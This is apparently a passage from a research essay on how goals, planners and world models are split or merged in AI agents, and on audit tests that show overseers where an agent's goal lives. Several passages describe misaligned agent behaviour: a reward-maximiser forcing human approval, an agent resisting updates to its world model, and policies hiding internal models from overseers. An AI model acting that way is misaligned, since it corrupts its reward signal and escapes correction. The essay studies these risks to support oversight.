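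Plan2Explore replaces all three components that can hold a goal, which are the reward model, the policy and the value function. The new policy and value function start from scratch, so no behavior learned during exploration carries over. This is a much more thorough change than swapping the reward model in a finished agent, but it requires a new round of training.

Whether swapping the reward works also depends on how the world model got its data. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its world model for three other tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It failed at all three, doing about as well as a model trained on random exploration. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four tasks. The runner's world model had its own weights and a mostly predictive loss, but its data came from a policy that only ran forward.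 The old goal had limited what the model could predict, so swapping the reward was not enough to change what the agent could do.

*Forward-backward representations* aim to make the exchange almost instant. They rely on the fact that the value of an action is a sum over future situations, each multiplied by its reward. Suppose an agent has learned the following discounted frequencies of two outcomes:

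| Action | Mug in rack | Mug broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it quickly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Carry it slowly | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing the goal takes one line of arithmetic. If the only reward is 1 for racking the mug, carrying it quickly is worth 0.7 and is the best choice. If a breakage also has a reward of −1, carrying it quickly is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and carrying it slowly becomes the best choice at 0.6.

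The difficulty is that these frequencies depend on what the agent does afterwards, and the best thing to do afterwards depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), handle this by learning a whole family of policies, each labelled by a vector z. The frequency of a future situation s⁺ under policy π_z is split into two learned parts:

M(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

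To pursue a new reward function, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of situations to get z, then always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If F and B are exact, this gives an optimal policy for every possible reward function. Exact F and B exist for any finite environment if the vectors are long enough. For the ring with the vase, which has 20 states and two actions, slightly more than 40 numbers per vector would be enough. Larger environments require compression, which makes the guarantee approximate.

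F is not a world model in the ordinary sense, because it takes the task as an input and predicts where a particular policy will end up, not what a single action will cause. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the approach only "pseudo reward-free", because training requires task vectors, though not rewards. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) moves back towards separation by learning the representation from the actions in a fixed dataset, then using it to derive policies for particular tasks.

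In *World–Task Factorization for Robot Learning*, Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) take the division furthest by building the world model by hand instead of learning it. They argue that learned world models mix physical regularities with task preferences. A robot arm's joint limits stay the same when its reward changes, so their system encodes facts like these in a network of equations that training never alters. People also write the cost functions. Each cost function can usually produce several possible adjustments to the robot's motion, and a small learned policy sets the weight of each adjustment.

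The system outperformed end-to-end learning on a search by several robots, a handover between two arms and a set of pressure-plate puzzles. It also handled larger teams and new obstacles without retraining. It depends on engineers being able to write down the relevant physics, which is easier for joint limits than for an animal's movements. The goal is still split between the cost functions, which list what the robot should achieve, and the learned policy, which contains the priorities among those aims. Those priorities may be what an overseer most needs to know.

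### Retargeting the search

These systems have a place for the goal because their designers made one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asks whether people could do the same to an AI that developed its goal during training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he proposes three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions.
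2. Find the general-purpose search process that the AI uses to pursue goals.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

The plan assumes that the AI has such a concept and such a search. A model-predictive controller has the search by design, and the third step is routine. People retarget V-JEPA 2-AC every time they give it a new goal picture. The plan is hard to carry out in a network where nobody designed a search.

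Wentworth argues that if the plan worked, people would set the AI's goal directly, which would eliminate the *inner alignment* problem, the risk that an AI learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. People would still have to choose a good goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values".

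The main objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* is that efficient search uses many shortcuts that suit one particular goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with many rules of thumb about which positions lead to a win. Those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if someone retargeted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. An AI that considers ten plans, or even a million, depends heavily on the process that proposes them, and changing how it chooses among the plans would leave that process the same. The MuZero example shows the same problem on a small scale, since the prior proposes the moves.

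Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also argued that a capable AI would need a general way to produce new shortcuts, because it would constantly have to solve new subproblems. As an example of people doing this, he listed the jobs that one acquaintance had taken on within a couple of years, which included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and prototyping an office. Retargeting would change only the outermost goal and leave the AI free to set its own subgoals.

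His critic accepted that an AI could be built that way but still expected real ones to be more specialised. Another commenter worried that a retargeted AI would lose out to AIs that had kept their specialised shortcuts. That worry seems right for a chess engine, but less clearly so for a system that has to handle thousands of different tasks. In either case, retargeting probably needs to be followed by some retraining, as it was in Plan2Explore, so that the proposals fit the new goal.

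### When the learned values differ from the reward

Retargeting matters because an agent's reward function may be a poor description of what the agent has come to pursue. Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's intrinsic cost, analyses this problem for a hypothetical AI with a brain-like design. Its designers write a reward function, and a learned value function scores the AI's plans, which consist of concepts from its world model. *The technical alignment problem*, part of his introduction to the subject, divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment requires a reward function that reflects what the designers intend, and inner alignment requires a value function that scores a plan according to the rewards it would actually bring.

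A mismatch can arise because the value function was trained on only some situations. Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward when its owner presses an approval button, and in training the owner presses it when the table is clear. The value function may come to favour clear tables, mugs that are out of sight, or a pleased owner. All three earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different plans when the dishwasher is full. Inspecting the reward function would not show which of these the robot had learned, because the reward depends only on the button.

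More training would correct the mismatch, but Byrnes thinks this has its own danger. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes reward as gradually sculpting an AI's motivations until they predict reward better and better. This tends to go too far, and the AI exploits mistakes in the reward function. If human approval brings reward, the AI's best plan may be to force people to approve. A robot that had learned to like clear tables would be safer than one that had learned exactly what its reward function rewards.

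This complicates the case for current-reward optimisation, which assumes that the present reward function is the right judge of plans. It also means inner alignment is not always desirable on its own. If the reward function is flawed, an overseer might prefer a value function that departs from it in the right direction, but would have to read the value function to know whether it does.

### What the goal refers to

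Even if engineers control all three components and know they want the cat to be safe, they still have to connect the words "the cat is safe" to the robot's latent state. Wentworth calls this *The Pointers Problem* in a 2020 post and argues that it is harder than deciding what to value.

Wentworth starts from the claim that people care about things in their own models of the world, not about sense data. A cat's owner wants the cat to be safe even when nobody is looking, not just to look safe on camera. An AI that learns only from people's reactions can miss this difference. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves in the news, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. Asking people to rank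 the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't foresee all the consequences.

So the AI has to translate from the human model to its own. If it used the human model instead, it would inherit that model's errors and predict badly. But some of the things people care about may have no counterpart in the AI's model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and no fact about the world settles whether the wish has come true. Wentworth is more hopeful about natural concepts such as trees, which even an alien could discover. *The pointer resolution problem* describes a case between these extremes, where an AI may have a concept for what people care about, but a very fuzzy one.

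Even a good translation can fail when the world model changes, as with LeCun's fixed cost function. Everitt and colleagues give an example in their discussion of rewards based on beliefs. Suppose the robot's world model represents a mug by two numbers, the probability that it is intact and the probability that it is broken, and the reward equals the first number. A mug that is probably intact is represented as (0.9, 0.1) and gives a reward of 0.9. After retraining, the model stores the two probabilities in the opposite order. The same mug is now (0.1, 0.9) and gives a reward of 0.1, while a broken one gives close to 1. The robot now has a reason to break mugs, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

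Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans for such changes may have a reason to stop people from updating its world model. An agent that ignores the changes has no such reason, but after the update it will act on the reversed goal unless someone also updates the reward function. Separation makes it easier to overlook that second update, because different teams can maintain the two components. In a jointly trained agent like Dreamer, the reward model keeps adjusting as the latent state changes.

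Instead of freezing the encoder, engineers can keep a set of labelled recordings and retrain the reward model on them after every update, as Plan2Explore does when it receives a new task. That would fix the reversed probabilities, but it would not help if the new world model no longer represented the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. If the update shows that something in the old goal never existed, as with the ghosts, no recording can supply the right label, and people would have to decide what they want instead.

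## How the policy absorbs the planner

A policy prior can preserve an old goal because of how it learns. MuZero trains its prior to imitate the results of its own searches, so the prior gradually learns to choose actions that used to require planning. Eventually the agent may act well with the planner switched off. It still has a world model and can search with it, but its behaviour depends much less on using the model to choose actions.

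### The training loop

The search uses the world model to improve on the prior, and training then moves the prior towards the search's visit counts, so the next search starts from a better prior. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, B had the higher search value but a prior of 5 percent, and a search of 50 simulations gave it 10 percent of the visits. If training raises B's prior to exactly 10 percent and the values stay the same, the next search gives B nine visits, or 18 percent. Further rounds raise its prior to 30, 44 and then about 60 percent, so after five rounds the prior favours B without any search.

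The prior now favors B without predicting B's consequences. If someone put a vase in the way, a prior acting alone would keep favoring B until new experience corrected it, unless it had learned to respond to vases.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how far this process had gone in Atari. They limited the fully trained MuZero to one simulation per move, so it just followed its prior. It still played well, which they suggest is because the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training. In Go, by contrast, the trained agent kept improving with much longer searches.

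Search still mattered for learning in Atari. When the team replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But MuZero could learn an effective policy for the same game with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions.

### Turning off the search

MuZero uses search in three ways: to produce the prior's training targets, to choose the moves that become training data, and to choose moves when the finished agent is tested. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what each use contributes.

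They used eight tasks. Three were simulated control problems: swinging up a two-joint pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand. The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, the simpler maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They rescaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 percent and the full MuZero got 100 percent. The table gives the median across tasks.

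| Search for training targets | Search for choosing training moves | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The agent in the fourth row trains as MuZero does but acts from its prior alone when tested. It keeps about nine-tenths of the full agent's score, so most of the benefit of search has passed into the policy. The two uses of search in training complement each other, since each adds about 20 points by itself and together they add about 44.

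The median hides large differences between tasks. The next table gives scores for the three agents that used deeper search in training but none at test time.

| Task | Search for both | Search for targets only | Search for data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
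| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |

In Hero, the policy does as well without the planner as with it. The exceptions are Acrobot, where removing search at test time cuts the agent's score by two-thirds, and Go, where it cuts the agent's win rate against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, from 72 to 40 percent. An overseer who studied the search tree would therefore learn a lot about why the agent wins at Go and much less about why it does well in Hero.

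Hamrick and colleagues also estimated the value of test-time search separately, by running trained agents with and without it. Across seven tasks, excluding Go, search raised scores by 7.4 percentage points. More search didn't generally help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because errors in the world model had compounded.

These numbers measure only scores, and two agents can earn the same score while making different moves. A search that rarely changes a move might still prevent an occasional disaster that barely affects the score. For example, a household robot that breaks one vase a year would lose almost no reward.

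Agents also learned reasonably good policies with search trees only two steps deep during training, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but worsened it in Minipacman. An agent's search tree may therefore not reveal any long-term plans, because the agent may never have needed them.

### A planner that depends on its policy

The policy takes over the planner's work, but the planner also comes to depend on the policy. To test this dependence, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy's prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper.

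Performance collapsed with any amount of search. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the one with the highest estimated value. An agent that did this played far worse than one that followed the prior. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the learned world model with the real game simulator. With a perfect simulator, the value function is the only learned part this search relies on, and it probably makes its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes.

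The test changed more than the prior. The breadth-first version used the highest value along each branch instead of the average, and chose the final move by value instead of by visits. Both changes make it easier for a single overestimate to decide the move. The uniform-prior test by He and colleagues was cleaner in this respect, and it also failed on two of their three tasks.

Planning didn't do much to help agents in new surroundings either. Hamrick's team trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than if they had trained on the new mazes. The team concluded that search can't make up for a policy and value function that don't generalise, and that if they do generalise,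 the agent may not need the model.

A more descriptive world model does not stop the policy from absorbing the search. MuZero's world model is not trained to predict observations, so the researchers tested whether this explained the results. They added a loss for reconstructing observations and repeated the main comparison on five tasks. Agents began improving sooner on four of them, and the Acrobot agent that used search only to compute training targets now earned some reward, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

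The study acknowledges that each agent learned a single task and that most of the environments were predictable and fully visible. A robot that has to follow new instructions in unfamiliar homes might get more from planning.

### Merging by design

MuZero has a planner, but its policy learned to do much of the planner's work. Other designers combine the predictor and the policy from the start. Training them with a joint loss shapes the predictor to suit the policy, and sharing weights lets the policy use whatever the network learns about moving objects. Sharing weights is especially attractive in robotics, where video is plentiful but recordings that include the robot's commands are scarce.

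A language model serves as both world model and policy from the beginning. It outputs probabilities for the next word, whether that word belongs to a web page it is predicting or to a command it is about to issue. WebDreamer, for example, uses language models both to propose clicks and to predict their results. If developers train such a model to issue better commands, they also change the weights that make its predictions. They could keep an older copy for the predictions, but that copy would lack anything the newer one had learned since.

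World action models bring the same arrangement to robots. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified World Models*, trained a *diffusion* model, which learns to restore data that has noise added to it. They add separate amounts of noise to the robot's action and to the next camera image. Full noise hides an item from the network completely, and zero noise supplies it as a known fact. The settings therefore decide which question the network answers:

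| Action | Next image | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Hidden | Policy, p(a given o) |
| Supplied | Generate | Action-conditioned predictor, p(o′ given o, a) |
| Generate | Supplied | Action that leads to a chosen result, p(a given o, o′) |
| Hidden | Generate | Video forecast, p(o′ given o) |

This gives an overseer a predictor that accepts a proposed action as input, although the predictor shares its weights with the policy. But the policy doesn't use that predictor. When the network chooses an action, it receives pure noise in place of the future image.

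Zhu and colleagues pretrained the merged model on 2,000 robot recordings and then fine-tuned it on five real tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging a towel. It succeeded in 76 percent of trials on average, compared with 52 percent for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that learns only to imitate actions. When they added visual distractions to four of the tasks, the merged model averaged about 70 percent and Diffusion Policy about 35 percent. Pretraining on another 2,000 videos without action labels raised the merged model's averages to 83 percent on the original tasks and 79 percent with distractions.

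Two of Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that shared weights don't explain all of the merged model's advantage. When they skipped pretraining and used only the demonstrations for each task, the merged model and Diffusion Policy did about equally well, so the advantage seems to come from making better use of large datasets. PAD, an earlier model that also predicts images and actions together, averaged only 20 percent on the five tasks, well below Diffusion Policy, which they attribute largely to the way PAD takes in images.

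*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford, turns a pretrained video generator into a policy, world model and value function at once. It inserts the action, the resulting state and its value into the video as if they were extra frames. Half of each training batch trains the network to act, a quarter to predict the result of a given action, and a quarter to estimate values. The system succeeded in 98.5 percent of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and in 67.1 percent on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

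The joint predictions contributed little of this. Training the policy to output only actions and the world model to output only future states lowered the success rate on LIBERO from 98.5 to 97.0 percent. Starting from random weights instead of the pretrained video generator lowered it to 94.6 percent.

When the same team wanted the robot to plan, they went back to two networks. The original model had learned from demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, and it sometimes failed to predict mistakes such as losing grip of a bag's slider. So the team fine-tuned a copy on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, and devoted 90 percent of the training to predictions and values. The original network proposed actions, and the copy predicted and scored their results.

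Planning this way raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, although each decision took about five seconds. A version that scored actions directly, without predicting their outcomes, did worse. These results are some evidence for keeping the predictor and the policy separate, since the team could improve the predictor without changing the policy. But they don't isolate the effect of the separation, because the planning system also had new data and more time to compute.

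The largest gains come from DreamZero, a 14-billion-weight model that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. It generates video of the next 1.6 seconds along with the robot's actions. In new surroundings, it completed 62.2 percent of the work on familiar kinds of task, compared with 27.4 percent for the best rival, which had learned from static images and text before its robot training. On tasks absent from DreamZero's training data, such as untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5 and 16.3 percent. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of those tasks raised DreamZero's average on them from 38.3 to 54.3 percent.

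These comparisons show the value of learning from video, but they don't show that prediction and action belong in one network. Ye and colleagues could have trained a video predictor and a second model to work out the actions. They chose a single network because they believe it keeps the video and the actions better aligned. Their ablations varied the data, the model's size and the way it generates video, but not the number of networks.

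DreamZero's forecast takes the instruction as an input but not a proposed action, so an overseer can't use it to compare alternative actions. It is still a good guide to what the robot is about to do. Most failures came from errors in the predicted video, and the robot did what the video showed even when it was wrong. If the video shows the arm hitting the cat, the overseer has a good reason to stop the robot.

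Pressure for speed may leave overseers without a clear video forecast. Generating a clear video requires several rounds of noise removal, and cutting them from four to one lowered the score on a table-clearing task from 83 to 52 percent. The team then trained a version to produce precise actions while its video was still noisy. With a single round, that version scored 74 percent and took 150 milliseconds instead of 350, so the robot no longer needs to generate a clear video before it acts.

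### Does the robot need its forecast?

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to predict video but had it choose actions from the current image alone, without a forecast. It succeeded 91.8 percent of the time on RoboTwin, a simulated test with more than 50 two-armed tasks. Two versions that predicted the future before acting succeeded 90.6 and 91.3 percent of the time. Without video prediction in training, the model's success rate fell to 83.8 percent. Much as in Hamrick's result for games, most of the benefit of predicting the future had passed into the policy during training.

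That conclusion holds for familiar conditions. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* compared policies with and without access to the predicted future, using the same architecture for both. The table gives success rates on LIBERO and a harder variant.

| Test | Reads the future | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
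| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, seen only in videos without action labels | 69.9% | 5.9% |

On tasks that the robot had only watched, it usually succeeded with the forecast and nearly always failed without it. The forecast made little difference on familiar tasks, so a developer who tested only on those would conclude that it was almost useless. *GlanceWAM* (2026) likewise reports that imagining future images improved results on RoboCasa by 7.8 percent. The system generates those images only occasionally and in the background, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them.

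But the useful part of the forecast may not be something a person can watch. In a further experiment on one group of LIBERO tasks, the researchers ran the video network only once, with pure noise in place of the future frames. This produced no picture but gave the policy nearly all of the benefit. Nine more rounds, enough to produce a clear picture of the future, added at most 1.8 points. In such a system, as in *iWAM*, prediction influences the action, but the overseer has no preview to inspect.

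### Tests of separation

These experiments suggest five tests that an auditor could use to find out how much of the planner's work has moved into the policy, which an architecture diagram can't show. Each test concerns a different aspect of separation, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Sign of separation | Sign of absorption or merging |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the search | Behaviour gets much worse | Behaviour barely changes |
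| Make the prior uniform | The search still finds good actions | The search fails |
| Exchange the reward | The agent pursues the new goal | The agent keeps its old habits |
| Freeze the model and retrain the policy | The new policy learns a different task | It learns only tasks close to the old one |
| Probe the model for the current task | The probe does no better than guessing | The probe identifies the task |

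The easiest test is to remove the search. The auditor should compare scores and also count how often the chosen action changes, and should include unfamiliar situations. A kitchen robot that acts the same without its planner in its usual kitchen might depend on the planner completely in a new one. For a world action model, the equivalent test is to hide the predicted future from the policy. Large changes in the policy's actions would show that the prediction affects them, but not that the prediction is accurate.

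Searching with a uniform prior tests whether the planner can judge actions that the policy wouldn't have suggested, as it must when an overseer asks about alternatives. The auditor has to keep the rest of the search the same, which the breadth-first experiment didn't do, and allow enough simulations. Atari has up to 18 actions and therefore 324 two-action sequences, so MuZero's usual 50 simulations can't cover two steps with a uniform prior. If a larger search also fails, running it in a real simulator can help to locate the fault. Success there would point to a fault in the world model, while continued failure would point to one in the value function.

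To find which component holds the robot's goal, an auditor first replaces only the reward model, for instance with one that rewards leaving mugs on the table. If the robot still loads the dishwasher, the auditor replaces the value function and then the prior, and notes which replacement changes the behaviour. We can't predict the outcome from Hamrick's experiments, because each agent in them had one task and one reward throughout.

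DreamZero has no reward model to exchange, but an auditor could test it by giving it a video and an instruction that conflict. In theory, the instruction affects the robot's actions only through the predicted video, but the same network receives both. The auditor could supply a video of the arm picking up a mug along with an instruction to wipe the table. If the arm reaches for the mug, the video is guiding the action, whereas if it wipes the table, the instruction is affecting the action without going through the video.

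In the fourth test, the auditor freezes the world model, discards the policy and value function, and trains new ones for another task. Success shows that the model is useful beyond the policy it was trained with. If the test fails, the old policy may have shaped the model's weights, or it may only have limited the model's data, as happened with the cheetah that had only ever run forward. Retraining the same model on more varied data, without any signal from a policy, would help to distinguish these explanations. Success is also harder to interpret when the parts share weights. In an agent like Dreamer 4, whose transformer stays frozen during the last phase of training, a new policy head would use features already shaped by learning to imitate people.

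The last test is whether the world model represents what the agent is trying to do. The auditor gives the agent the same scene and history under several different tasks, then trains a probe to identify the task from the latent state. The scenes must match because the probe could otherwise infer the task from visible clues, such as a mug the robot is already carrying. A successful probe shows that the latent state contains information about the goal, but not that this information affects the predictions. To test that, the auditor should also hold the proposed action fixed and change only the task. If the predictions change, the model's predicted dynamics depend on the goal, as TD-MPC2's design allows.

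## World models hidden inside policies

Those five tests don't rule out a second world model inside the policy. Suppose the kitchen robot's official world model omits the vase, but its policy has learned from experience what happens when the arm hits the vase. A preview would show no vase, and the robot would act on information that its overseer can't see.

### What competence implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any policy that achieves a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, however the policy was built or trained.

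They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It takes a goal as input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. These can be combined into a chain ("clean the kitchen, then return to the charger") or a choice between two chains, where achieving either counts as success. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to a given depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least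 72 percent of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a mug stays upright 70 percent of the time when the robot releases it over the rack. A tester who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- *Task A*: raise the arm, then release a mug over the rack ten times, with at most k mugs staying upright.
- *Task B*: lower the arm, then release a mug over the rack ten times, with more than k staying upright.

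The robot's first movement shows which task it has chosen. The tester repeats the question with higher values of k, which make A easier and B harder.

| k | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A when k reaches 7. The algorithm subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The tester needs to see only the robot's first movement each time, so the robot never has to drop a mug. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ at 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

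Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model. If p is a true transition probability and p̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.022 at depth 10,001. An agent with any real success at very long tasks must therefore contain an accurate model.

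The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a released mug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shattering, an agent with δ = 0.1 could be wrong by almost 0.005 at depth 101, nearly five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents don't need to learn some unlikely transitions, although these may be the ones an overseer cares about most.

The theorem also doesn't cover parts of the world that the agent's goals never involve. The tester can recover a transition probability only if the agent is competent at about n goals built around that transition. A robot that can reach any position on the ring but can't pursue goals about the vase need not have learned what breaks the vase.

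### Agents that look one step ahead

The guarantee does not hold for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve with their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If one grip holds a mug 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the best choice is the same as if the figures were 6 and 5 percent. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect myopic policy places no bounds on the transition probabilities. In an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about how likely those effects are.

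### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, so the method can work on agents that are competent only on average.

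But each of these agents had learned an explicit world model and used it to choose its actions, and the algorithm observed only those actions. The experiment shows that a tester can recover a model that is known to be there, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without one develops its own.

The theorem doesn't show that the policy simulates anything either. In principle, an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would meet its conditions. A tester could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in the agent predicts the next state. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

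The algorithm estimates the true dynamics, but an auditor looking for a hidden model wants to know what the agent expects. The same queries can answer this if the auditor instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The switching point then reveals the agent's estimate, whether or not it is right.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes two of the original assumptions. The result still holds for policies that choose at random, but the estimates are worse because an agent can mix several actions without learning exactly which is best. The result can also hold when the agent sees only part of the state, but not always. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy.

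### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent with a fixed rule for each state and goal will fall below any required level of competence once the goals are deep enough, because small weaknesses multiply. A robot that is 99 percent as good as possible at one step is about 37 percent as good as possible at a task that needs 100 such steps in a row.

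So they certify single transitions. The tester offers the agent similar bets about one transition, and each answer sets an upper or lower limit on its probability, assuming a failure rate of δ. If the true probability lies within all the limits, and the agent chooses the lower count at least once, the transition passes. The error for a certified transition is then at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

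In a 20-state test with goals of depth 100, the new bound guaranteed an error below 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier bound. The new bound is tighter only for competent agents and moderate depths. Its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the earlier bound eventually becomes tighter.

In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but when it had to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit learned model.

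The tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. Certification can therefore confirm that an agent's expectations match known facts, but it can't reveal facts that only the agent has learned. Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent performs badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't separate an agent's goal from its way of pursuing it.

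### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Researchers have found more direct evidence by looking inside networks that were built without a world model and learned only from reward. Most of it comes from Sokoban, where an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC, which repeats its computation several times before each move. It solved 99 percent of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5 percent more of them, as a planner might if given extra time. A simpler recurrent network did not improve when made to wait.

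Rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before acting.

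Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short one. They used the directions the probes had found to alter the network's internal state, marking the short route as one the agent would never use and the start of the long route as its next move. With this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8 percent of trials, and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random directions of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plan the probes detected.

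*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a plan inside the network can be used to predict the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. It also describes the agent pacing in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

The follow-up paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained part of the mechanism. It found that certain channels of the network's memory represent movement in particular directions. A strong value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Small sets of weights extend each path to the square where the next push would take the box, and negative values at walls stop impossible moves. If a path hits an obstacle, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can replace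 it.

Wiping the long-term memory of these path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The researchers also improved the agent by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. It then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. The model is private in that no architecture diagram would show it. It contains rules for extending a box's path, but it is much less than a simulator because it has no interface for an overseer to propose an arbitrary move and get back the resulting board.

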